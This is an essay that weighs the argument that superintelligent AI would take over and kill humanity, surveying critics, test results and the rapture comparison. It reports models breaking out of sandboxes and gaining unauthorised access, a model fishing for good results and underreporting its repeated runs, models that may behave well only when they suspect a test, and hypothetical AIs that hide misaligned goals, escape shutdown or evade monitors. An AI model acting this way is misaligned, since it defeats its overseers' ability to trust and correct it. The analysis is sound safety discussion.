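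An AI that stays switched on often has more choices open to it than one that is switched off, so a tendency to keep choices open could favour survival in particular cases. But Gallow warns against equating that tendency with a tendency to survive. The survival of a new and disruptive agent might also make the future less predictable, which would count slightly against survival.

Random desires wouldn't be safe, however. Gallow also proved a minimum chance that Sia would choose any given action. If she had three actions available and one was disempowering humanity, the chance that she would choose it would be at least 25 percent, which is alarmingly high. Each extra action halves the minimum, so with twenty it is about 1 in 500,000. The result is therefore no reason for alarm or comfort unless we know what Sia's real options are.

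Other critics question the concepts involved. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationally pursuing a goal does not require preserving it. This fits poorly with Gallow's finding that Sia would tend to keep her desires. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the accounts he considers supports the conclusion that such an AI would be dangerous.

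In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that most possible goals favour power, but finds that it often has little predictive value. Without knowing an agent's goals, nobody can say whether a laboratory or a large bank account would give it more useful power. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would put almost every outcome within reach, including the best one for almost any goal.

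Tarsney's result helps the doom argument, because a superintelligence might have that chance. It also means that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do if it could take over. But his result, like Gallow's, assumes goals chosen at random. Developers train their models, so the argument also depends on what goals training produces.

### What training selects

In training, a model is scored only on its behaviour, so two models that behave identically in every training task get the same scores, whatever their goals. A model can therefore do very well in training without having learned the goal its developers intended.

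Sometimes the score is wrong, a problem researchers call reward mis-specification. In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end instead.

Language models that flatter their users are a more familiar example. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats flattery as evidence against instrumental convergence, because a flattering model defers to people too much. Flattery does count against the idea that today's models are generally defiant. But if people rate pleasing answers more highly, training will favour those answers over true ones, and will then have produced something its developers didn't want.

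An AI can also learn the wrong goal when its training score is correct. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, so collecting keys helped it succeed in training. When they put it in an environment with many more keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. The agent had learned something that matched the intended goal in training but not elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

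The most worrying possibility involves an AI that understands it is in training. Suppose one model's goal is to be helpful. Another's only goal is to calculate decimals of pi, but it can work out that its trainers will change that goal if it refuses to help. Both models help and get full marks, so the trainers can't tell them apart by their scores. Training might still favour the helpful model for some other reason, such as it being easier to learn.

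The pi model would behave well only while helping people served its goal. Bostrom warned that if such an agent came to expect more decimals of pi from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is a fictional AI of this kind.

Thorstad accepts that training will leave some errors, but he wants an argument that they would be catastrophic. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. He also thinks a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely than the chest-opening agent to mistake a means for an end. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave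 sensible moral reasons.

This is a good answer to the old fear of a machine too literal-minded to understand a request. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do, because under the orthogonality thesis an AI could understand morality perfectly without acting on it. Current models sometimes describe their own misconduct accurately and continue it. In the research test by Owen and Bye, for instance, Fable 5 noted that it was repeating runs to fish for good results, then barely mentioned the repeats in its report.

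### Whether a language model has goals at all

The writer Richard Seymour makes the strongest conceptual objection to the third premise. He rejects the assumption behind all these arguments, that an AI has goals of its own. His article, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is mostly about the commercial uses of doom talk.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour describes a language model as a fixed function that runs only when someone uses it, with no inner life and therefore no more goals than a thermostat has. Researchers who talk about its goals are adopting what philosophers call the intentional stance, predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This may work well in the situations they have tested, but the "goal" is just their name for a regular pattern in what the model does.

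Seymour complains that believers in the doom scenario then treat the pattern of behavior as an inner cause. Suppose people see an agent keep working on a task despite obstacles, and say that it wants to finish. They then conclude that it would also want to stay switched on. The behavior they saw justifies saying that it wants to finish, but the further conclusion requires something inside the AI that would produce similar behavior in a new situation. Gallow raises a related doubt, asking why smart technology should need desires, since most technology does its job without any.

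The usual reply is that only the behaviour matters. A chess program doesn't want to win, but it predictably chooses strong moves. Omohundro's argument was about systems that behave "as if" they were maximising something. Bostrom wrote that his orthogonality thesis could be true of a system with nothing like human beliefs or desires.

The thermostat comparison also leaves out that when an agent's first method fails, it can try another, including one its makers never thought of. If someone covers a radiator, the thermostat just keeps the heating on.

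An agent includes both a model and the program around it, which stores the goal as text. Tarsney similarly argues that language models are not very agentic on their own but can be part of systems that are. The stored goal is a cause of the agent's actions, because changing the text changes what the agent does. The goal leads to a smaller one, such as finding a password, when the model writes that down as the next step.

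So the reply works for harm an agent does during a task. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, the company has the same problem whether or not the agent wanted anything.

The reply supports only part of the premise. A person wrote the stored goal, and it normally ends with the task. The doom scenario requires an unintended goal that persists across tasks and still guides the AI when it is far more powerful. Nobody has seen how an AI would behave in that position. Predicting it requires evidence about what happens inside models, and Seymour's objection still applies here.

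But he hasn't shown that a lasting goal is impossible. Training gives a model the ability to write computer programs by adjusting the model's numbers, and that ability is there every time the model runs. Training could give a model a lasting tendency to pursue some goal in the same way.

### Unwanted behaviour in tests

Recent tests have found many cases of AI models doing things nobody asked for. Many of these tests involve sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In Anthropic's tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

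Merely reaching outside the sandbox is more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models did this in a fifth to a third of tempting scenarios, though they went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the rate of reaching outside by up to 96 percent.

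According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a British government test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases. It found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In most of those records, the model had little chance to do anything of the kind, so the risk can't be taken as four in 481 million.

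These results show that capable models sometimes break rules, but there is usually a simpler explanation than a lasting hidden goal. An agent that takes a password to finish its task may have no further goal once the task is over. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. An AI that attacks a real target it takes for a practice one is dangerous, but it isn't necessarily pursuing a goal of its own. It would be better evidence of a hidden goal if a model pursued the same unassigned end in many unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at them.

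The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent may be strong evidence that developers can train unwanted behaviour away, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

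A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might break the rules far more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios, always behaves well in those, and breaks the rules in 3.1 percent of all scenarios. Every violation must then come from the 4 percent in which it suspects nothing. It would be breaking the rules in about 78 percent of those, and it might do the same in real use. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the same test result could occur with a rate of only 3.1 percent in real use.

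These are illustrations, not estimates, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider whether it is in a test without believing that it is. A model that suspects a test could also behave worse, if it concludes that no real person would be hurt. A falling rate could mean that a model has become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

In August, before Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it "very unlikely" that the models it covered had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. AISI's figure makes that limitation much harder to dismiss for Mythos 5.2.

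## Whether humans would lose control, and whether they would die

Developers can repair an AI with the wrong goals as long as they notice the problem and can still stop or retrain the system. The fourth premise of the doom scenario is that they could not do so with a superintelligence, and the fifth is that everyone would then die. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humanity would go extinct. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance of one that kills most people at half that, 11 percent.

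### Why switching it off might fail

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans fighting a superintelligence would be like cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army, which would defeat them with weapons they had never imagined. According to Kraus, they also argue that a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, because computer chips switch much faster than brain cells fire, and that it could copy itself in minutes. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would do almost three years of human thinking in a day.

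On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people couldn't rely on turning the machine off, because "a smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue". If a misaligned AI behaved well while it was weak, as Bostrom warned it might, its owners would have no reason to turn it off until it acted against them. It would wait to do that until it expected their attempt to turn it off to fail, for example because it had copies running on computers they didn't know about.

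People might also be unwilling to use the switch, because hospitals, banks and armies could depend on the AI by then, and a company that shut down its own system would leave its rivals' systems running. Even an agreed shutdown would be hard to verify. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

Developers could try to keep a dangerous AI on isolated computers. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that "they won't", which is reasonable, since companies earn money by connecting their models to customers' systems. In July 2026, models also got out of test environments meant to contain them.

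### What humans would have on their side

Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". Stockfish beats every human from an equal position, but a grandmaster can beat it if it starts without its queen. A new superintelligence would start at a much greater disadvantage, because people would own the data centres, the power stations and the chip factories.

An AI would need people to maintain its supply of electricity and spare parts until robots could replace the workers. If it wrecked the economy before then, it would lose both, which is why Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, keeps most of humanity alive for years. This dependence gives people some protection against being killed early on, but less against losing control, because an AI could depend on people without answering to them, as kings did with peasants.

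Kraus finds several possible defences in the Sable story. The company could have stopped when Sable's thoughts became unreadable, or protected the model's weights better, and laboratories could have tightened their security. He also suggests having cheap, fast models check other models' memories, outputs and messages for signs of a plot.

If a takeover requires fifty steps and the monitors have an independent 5 percent chance of catching each one, the AI gets through all fifty only about 8 percent of the time. But if the monitors can't recognise the AI's methods, they will miss all fifty. People also have to act on what the monitors find, and the committee in *AI 2027* fails to do so.

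Kraus notes that billions of other highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and they might resist a takeover by any one system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus thinks alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent this, because a conspiracy among many agents is fragile if even a few of them would report it.

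However, billions of agents might not be independent guards. Daniel Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that one to five companies might each run one to three leading models, with a million copies of each. That would be only about ten minds. Copies of one model would probably share its flaws, and ten minds could agree much more easily than a billion.

People might also have time to react. Kraus complains that nobody in the Sable story suspects an AI of causing the plague, although by then AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Events in 2026 partly support both views. After the July break-ins, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and the heads of four companies endorsed slowing down, but the American president called the whole thing a hoax.

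The time available also depends on how gradually AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AIs into those weak enough to study safely and those powerful enough to end human control. They say that relying on safety methods that worked on the first group would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus says they don't explain why the division between the two groups would be so sharp. If the change is more gradual, some AIs will probably be capable enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed, or too poor at judging their chances to wait. A failed attempt would be a much clearer warning than anything seen in 2026.

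### Conitzer's three levels

How much these advantages are worth depends on what kind of AI people would face. In October 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, held a meeting at which one group had to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from repairing security holes in software to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. A member of the group, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, concluded that the participants had been picturing different outcomes. Apart from the possibility that self-improvement fizzles out, he describes three levels:

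1. A much stronger version of present AI. It breaks into computers and proves theorems with ease, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist.
2. An AI that acts widely in the physical world. It might run robot factories and build new ones, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. An AI whose understanding of the world is so different that people can't follow what it is doing, even while they watch the results.

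At the third level, Conitzer thinks consulting humans might be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but it can't say anything useful about the move, and afterwards it will have little idea what happened.

Control means something different at each level. At the first level, people still run the factories, and keeping control is mostly a matter of computer security. Dario Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents might take over the internet belongs at this level. At the second level, owning factories may not help much if the AI directs the robots inside them, though people could still understand its plans and object. At the third level, people might keep a formal right to approve every decision but have no real control.

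Human approval could become a formality well before that. Conitzer describes a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone whom an opaque computer program has labelled "high-risk". He doubts that the judge will often overrule the program. If experienced judges defer to a simple system on a familiar question, engineers would find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that argued that an even more capable successor was safe.

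Some of the disagreement about containment comes from this difference in levels. Kraus's monitors could work against an AI whose reasoning people can follow, but would be much less useful at the third level. Conitzer sees hints of the third level in Sable's strange way of thinking, though humans could do most of what Sable does to take over. He contrasts this with Anthropic's June essay, whose account of life after self-improvement doesn't seem to reach the third level and may not reach the second.

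Conitzer knows of no good argument that a real takeoff would stop at one level rather than another. Some people believe that humans can eventually understand anything, which would rule out the third level. Conitzer is unsure whether they are right, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively.

People can sometimes control what they don't understand. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still compare the survival rates of two hospitals. Judging by results works when the results come quickly and mistakes do limited damage, so it might be enough for many decisions an AI makes. It would not help with a decision nobody can reverse, such as giving a new AI control of the power grid and the army.

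Many researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research that humans find too difficult. Conitzer calls fully automating this work a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that takes over the research would be the last piece of alignment work humans did. If they got it wrong, they would have no chance to correct it. Using AI for only part of the research avoids this problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. If they are right, even partial help would be hard to use.

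### How quickly the physical world could change

An AI at the second level has to build things, and faster thinking only partly speeds up building. Anthropic expects that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industry produces goods or how societies organise themselves. More intelligence can't shorten the decades it takes to observe a drug's long-term effects, or bring forward an election whose date is fixed by a constitution. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go. If a factory takes one year to design and three years to build, an AI that designs it instantly saves only a quarter of the time.

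Some of these limits would not apply to an AI trying to seize power. Drug trials take years because people want to know that a drug is safe, and elections wait for their scheduled date because people obey the constitution. An AI that ignored safety and the constitution could skip both delays. Factories, mines and power stations are a more dependable obstacle, because somebody would still have to build them.

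Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would shorten this work as well. It could replace some experiments with simulations and learn more from existing data. It could also design machines with safety margins wide enough to allow for gaps in its knowledge, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this might save a great deal of time, but doubts that inventing microscopic self-copying factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

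Anthropic thinks capable robots might arrive soon after self-improving AI. Companies would have good commercial reasons to build them, and in *AI 2027* governments willingly build robot factories during an arms race. Physical delays make a takeover within days or weeks much less likely, but they are a weaker objection to a takeover that takes several years and uses factories people built for their own purposes.

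### Why an AI in control would kill people

An AI might harm humans without malice because they could get in the way of its goal, according to *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in Claims Journal. For example, people might switch it off or build a rival superintelligence with different goals.

The other motive would be to use humans, or the things they need to live, for something else. *But why would the AI kill us?* extends Yudkowsky's remark about atoms to energy, since living things contain a lot of it. People could also die as a by-product of other activity, which is one possible reading of how the Sable story ends. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a separate premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that the AI will almost surely want something that destroys humanity "as a side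 effect".

The obstacle motive is a poor reason to expect extinction, because it weakens as the AI gets stronger. An AI that had disarmed humanity and taken over human computers would gain little extra safety by killing the last survivors. The by-product motive strengthens as the AI expands, so the case for extinction depends mainly on it.

A common objection is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest could leave the planet alone. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would still be giving something up. He compared it to a man with $170 billion, who doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth.

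The reply holds if the AI doesn't care about people at all. But even slight concern might be enough if keeping people alive took only a tiny share of its resources, and a model trained on human writing could well acquire some. That share would be much larger at first, when the AI had only the Earth's resources and leaving people their farmland would slow it down. People's survival might depend on how the AI treated them during those years.

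Another hope is that humans would be valuable trading partners, a question the book addresses, according to *Resources for Chapter 5* on its website. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But that result assumes that each side keeps what it owns. If covering a farmer's field with solar panels would give the AI more than the farmer could offer in trade, the AI would do better by taking the field.

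### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, answered Coxon within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), named after a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon, Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but objects that a motive and superintelligence don't explain how an AI would annihilate humanity. He says he has never seen a doomer address that "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are imagining the largest war ever. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far but finds its account of extinction weak.

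Coxon more or less conceded the point about detail, writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison is a fair reason not to demand an exact plan, but Marcus can still ask how any plan would overcome the main obstacles, such as how many people there are and how widely they are spread.

A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied those obstacles in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

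The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI fired every warhead. The team considered disease a plausible route to extinction, though the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but a deliberate effort to heat the planet might. Overall, Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to cause but not impossible.

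Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless the AI met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep working after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

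This is good evidence against sudden extinction and supports Marcus's doubts about 2030, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after a takeover. The first requirement excludes extinction as a by-product, since an AI that covered the land with factories could kill everyone without wanting to. Vermeer's team also considered attacks on a world that humans still ran. Isolated communities might survive an epidemic, but they would have no obvious way to stop an AI that controlled the rest of the planet and had centuries to spread.

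The study covered only known dangers, and a superintelligence might invent others. That possibility is a reason to be less confident in the team's conclusion, but it isn't positive evidence that AI would cause extinction.

According to Claims Journal, many AI researchers worry less about an AI deciding to end humanity than about people using AI against their enemies. The RAND team found that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", though this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. In the team's scenario for a biological attack, humans were still in charge and carried out the attack.

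The largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology had a reassuring but limited result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. After eight weeks, 5.2 percent of those with AI had completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

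The trial doesn't show that AI was useless. Participants with AI generally got further through the steps, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models dated from mid-2025 and were several generations old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

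The trial also tested beginners, who had to decide what to ask and whether to trust the answers, whereas in the doom scenario the AI directs the work and can recruit experts. The trial still gives a reason for caution about test scores. The same models had done very well on written biology tests, but their scores were a poor guide to what people could do with the models' answers in a laboratory. Test scores might also be a poor guide to whether a more capable AI's plans would work in the physical world.

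### Losing control without dying

Losing control can also be temporary or partial. A swarm of agents might escape and damage computer networks for weeks before engineers defeated it by cleaning the machines one by one. Permanent loss of control is more serious, and it need not begin with an attack.

In a comment published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, a co-author of the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts a sudden takeover with a slow loss of human influence. The paper starts from the fact that governments and companies have always needed people. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders and taxpayers can demand a say in return for their taxes. If AI does the work and the fighting and produces most of the income, institutions lose much of their reason to serve the public. Each replacement of people with AI may be sensible and popular at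 the time, and the loss of influence doesn't require any AI to plot against anyone.

Anthropic similarly writes that a self-improving model could come to dominate the economy, and that nobody can easily predict what happens once human labour stops being competitive. It also says that rare faults in today's models could gradually become more frequent and harder to understand as the models build their successors, until people lose control.

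Gradual change gives people more time to object than a takeover would, and elections, courts and unions still work at the beginning. But people may find it hard to agree on when to object, because no single step looks like the one at which they lose control. They would also be trying to slow down something that was making many of them richer.

A small group of people might keep control while everyone else lost it. Kokotajlo warned in the same interview that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Past dictators needed officials and soldiers, who could desert them, but a ruler with obedient machines would need neither. AI alignment would make this outcome easier, since the machines would do what their owner intended.

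These endings can still lead to extinction later. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks it "could be more likely than not" that humans lose all power and go extinct, quickly or slowly. People without economic or political power would survive only as long as whoever held it chose to leave them land, food and energy. That could last indefinitely if the AI or its owners cared about them even slightly. In 2003, Nick Bostrom described a "false utopia" in which an AI delivers what people asked for but they permanently lose things essential to a good life. People in such a world might all be alive and comfortable but unable to change it.

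## The comparison with the religious rapture

Much of the doom scenario concerns events nobody has seen. Critics who call it a "digital rapture" suspect that people believe it for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

The idea of the rapture comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which Christ descends from heaven, dead believers rise, and living ones go up into the clouds to meet him. In the 1830s John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, taught that this would be a separate event before the Second Coming. In the version now common among American evangelicals, believers vanish without warning, and everyone else faces the tribulation, seven years of war and disaster under the Antichrist. Christ then returns, defeats the Antichrist and rules for a thousand years before the Last Judgment. Catholic and Orthodox churches, and many Protestant ones, don't teach a separate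 rapture.

Critics usually point to five features that this belief shares with beliefs about superintelligence. Some people expect superintelligence to save humanity and others expect it to kill everyone, and the two groups match the rapture in different ways:

| Feature | The rapture | Hopeful AI version | Fearful AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent date | Soon, though many preachers refuse to name a day | 2045, according to Ray Kurzweil | Often within years, though some refuse to give dates |
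| Sudden break in history | Believers vanish in an instant | Machine progress outruns human understanding | An intelligence explosion or a takeover |
| Power beyond understanding | God | A superintelligence that people can join | A superintelligence that people can't control |
| A few who see it coming | Believers who read the signs | Futurists who extrapolate trends in computing | Some AI researchers and Rationalists |
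| Salvation or destruction | Believers escape and others suffer | People live forever | Everyone dies, believers included |

The hopeful version is much closer to the religious one. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected people to "upload" their minds, copying the pattern of a brain into a computer where the person would live on as software. They also thought that machines with enough computing power could simulate the dead accurately enough to bring them back. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest".

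The fearful version has no rapture, because nobody escapes. Believing in the danger doesn't save anyone, and the AI doesn't judge people before it kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the disaster is avoidable and want governments to stop it, whereas in most Christian teaching the end is part of God's plan. The story of Jonah is a closer parallel. Jonah warned Nineveh that it would fall in forty days, its people repented, and God spared them.

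### From a science fiction joke to 2026

The comparison began as a joke about the hopeful version of the singularity. According to the SF Encyclopedia, a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the phrase and calls it "dismissive and ironic". A blog post, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009), read the phrase as aimed at "breathless enthusiasm" for uploading. Stross and Doctorow titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the later form of the phrase.

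Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the idea behind the joke. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In both he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world, expect it to be transformed soon, and look forward to living there in new and better bodies. He wrote that Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution and technology, rather than God, to bring about the change.

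Geraci argued that the difference between Western and Japanese attitudes to robots is evidence of religious influence. Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, attributes spiritual power to manufactured objects as well as natural ones. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada said that people there see a machine as "a friend or partner", a view very different from expecting it to replace the human body.

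Later ethnography covered fear as well as hope, including on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued on the forum that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Other members noticed the similarity to hell and to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet.

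By 2026 critics were applying the comparison mainly to the warnings. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides end-times stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment. Many AI executives believe in something like all six stages, but the doom scenario ends at the fourth, the threat to human survival.

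Three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the historian Nils Gilman published *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI to bring only immortality or extinction. Anyone who predicts only those two outcomes needs a reason to exclude the many others, such as a permanent loss of control in which people survive.

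Kelly also thinks the singularity will always seem about to happen, because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. This is true of exponential growth, whose curve has the same shape everywhere once rescaled. But in an intelligence explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last. That curve does have a distinct take-off region, and measurements could show whether AI is approaching it.

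### Three claims in one comparison

People who make the comparison may mean that the belief in AI doom has religious causes, that it does for believers what a religion does, or that it is false. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Religion is plausibly one cause. About four in ten American adults believe they are living in the end times, according to a Pew survey cited in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, so stories about the end of the world have a ready audience. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84 percent of those who answered the question about religion had no religious views, but people can absorb a style of story from their culture without sharing the faith behind it.

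The history of technological fears counts against religion as the main cause. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor looked for popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation and found almost none before 1914. In the 1860s trains and factories were already changing daily life, and Christianity was stronger than it is now, yet only some intellectuals worried that coal would run out. The popular fear appeared right after the First World War. If Christian habits of thought were enough to produce it, it should have appeared decades earlier. A simpler explanation is that people had seen what machine guns and artillery could do.

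The claim about function is also partly right. A belief that the world is in danger can give people a purpose, a community and a high opinion of their own importance. Gilman writes that "a small caste of initiates" believes it is overseeing the last judgment, and that this flatters company heads by making them prophets. Many Rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Thousands of its members have pledged to give away a tenth of their income, much like a tithe.

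Neither claim shows that the belief is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Pope Pius XII later welcomed the theory as support for the creation story, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked it partly because it sounded religious. None of this affected whether the theory was true. Most physicists accepted it after astronomers announced in 1965 that they had detected faint radiation left over from the early universe.

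Thelot nevertheless concludes from the similarities that the AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted on an effective altruism forum, spells out the reasoning: Christian predictions of the end are untrustworthy, AI predictions resemble them, and so people should trust climate scientists' warnings more than AI researchers'. The conclusion follows only if the shared features made the Christian predictions untrustworthy, but those predictions were untrustworthy because nobody had good evidence for them.

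The comparison does weaken one kind of evidence, testimony. If people in a close community would come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear gives outsiders no evidence that it is. This matters for the warnings of September 2026, many of which were appeals to the public to trust insiders' fears. But it only removes a reason to believe the scenario, without giving a reason to reject it. The arguments about self-improvement, goals and control still have to be judged on their merits.

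A related objection sets religion aside and counts failed predictions. DW's *When Will the World End?* (2023) says that people have predicted the apocalypse almost 200 times in 2,000 years. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses an argument by Ryan Briggs, who points out that, as far as anyone knows, such predictions have always failed. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from such a record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After 200 failures and no successes, it gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 percent.

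This is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a prediction. But it treats AI doom as the same kind of prediction as the 200, many of which were dates that people worked out from scripture. Yudkowsky (2024), in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, accepts this kind of estimate only when there is one defensible group of past cases and the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other. Someone else could compare superintelligence to the arrival of a far more capable competitor in an animal's habitat, which often ends badly for the animal. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to list it.

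### The Millerites, nuclear war and the year 2000

Three cases suggest that the five features don't reliably show that a prediction is false, because they don't separate past false alarms from real dangers.

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, read the 2,300 days mentioned in the Book of Daniel as years, counted them from 457 BC, and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers, the Millerites, eventually settled on October 22, 1844. When nothing happened, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre notes that reports of Millerites giving up their businesses are few and mostly anecdotal, and many may therefore have been less sure than they sounded.

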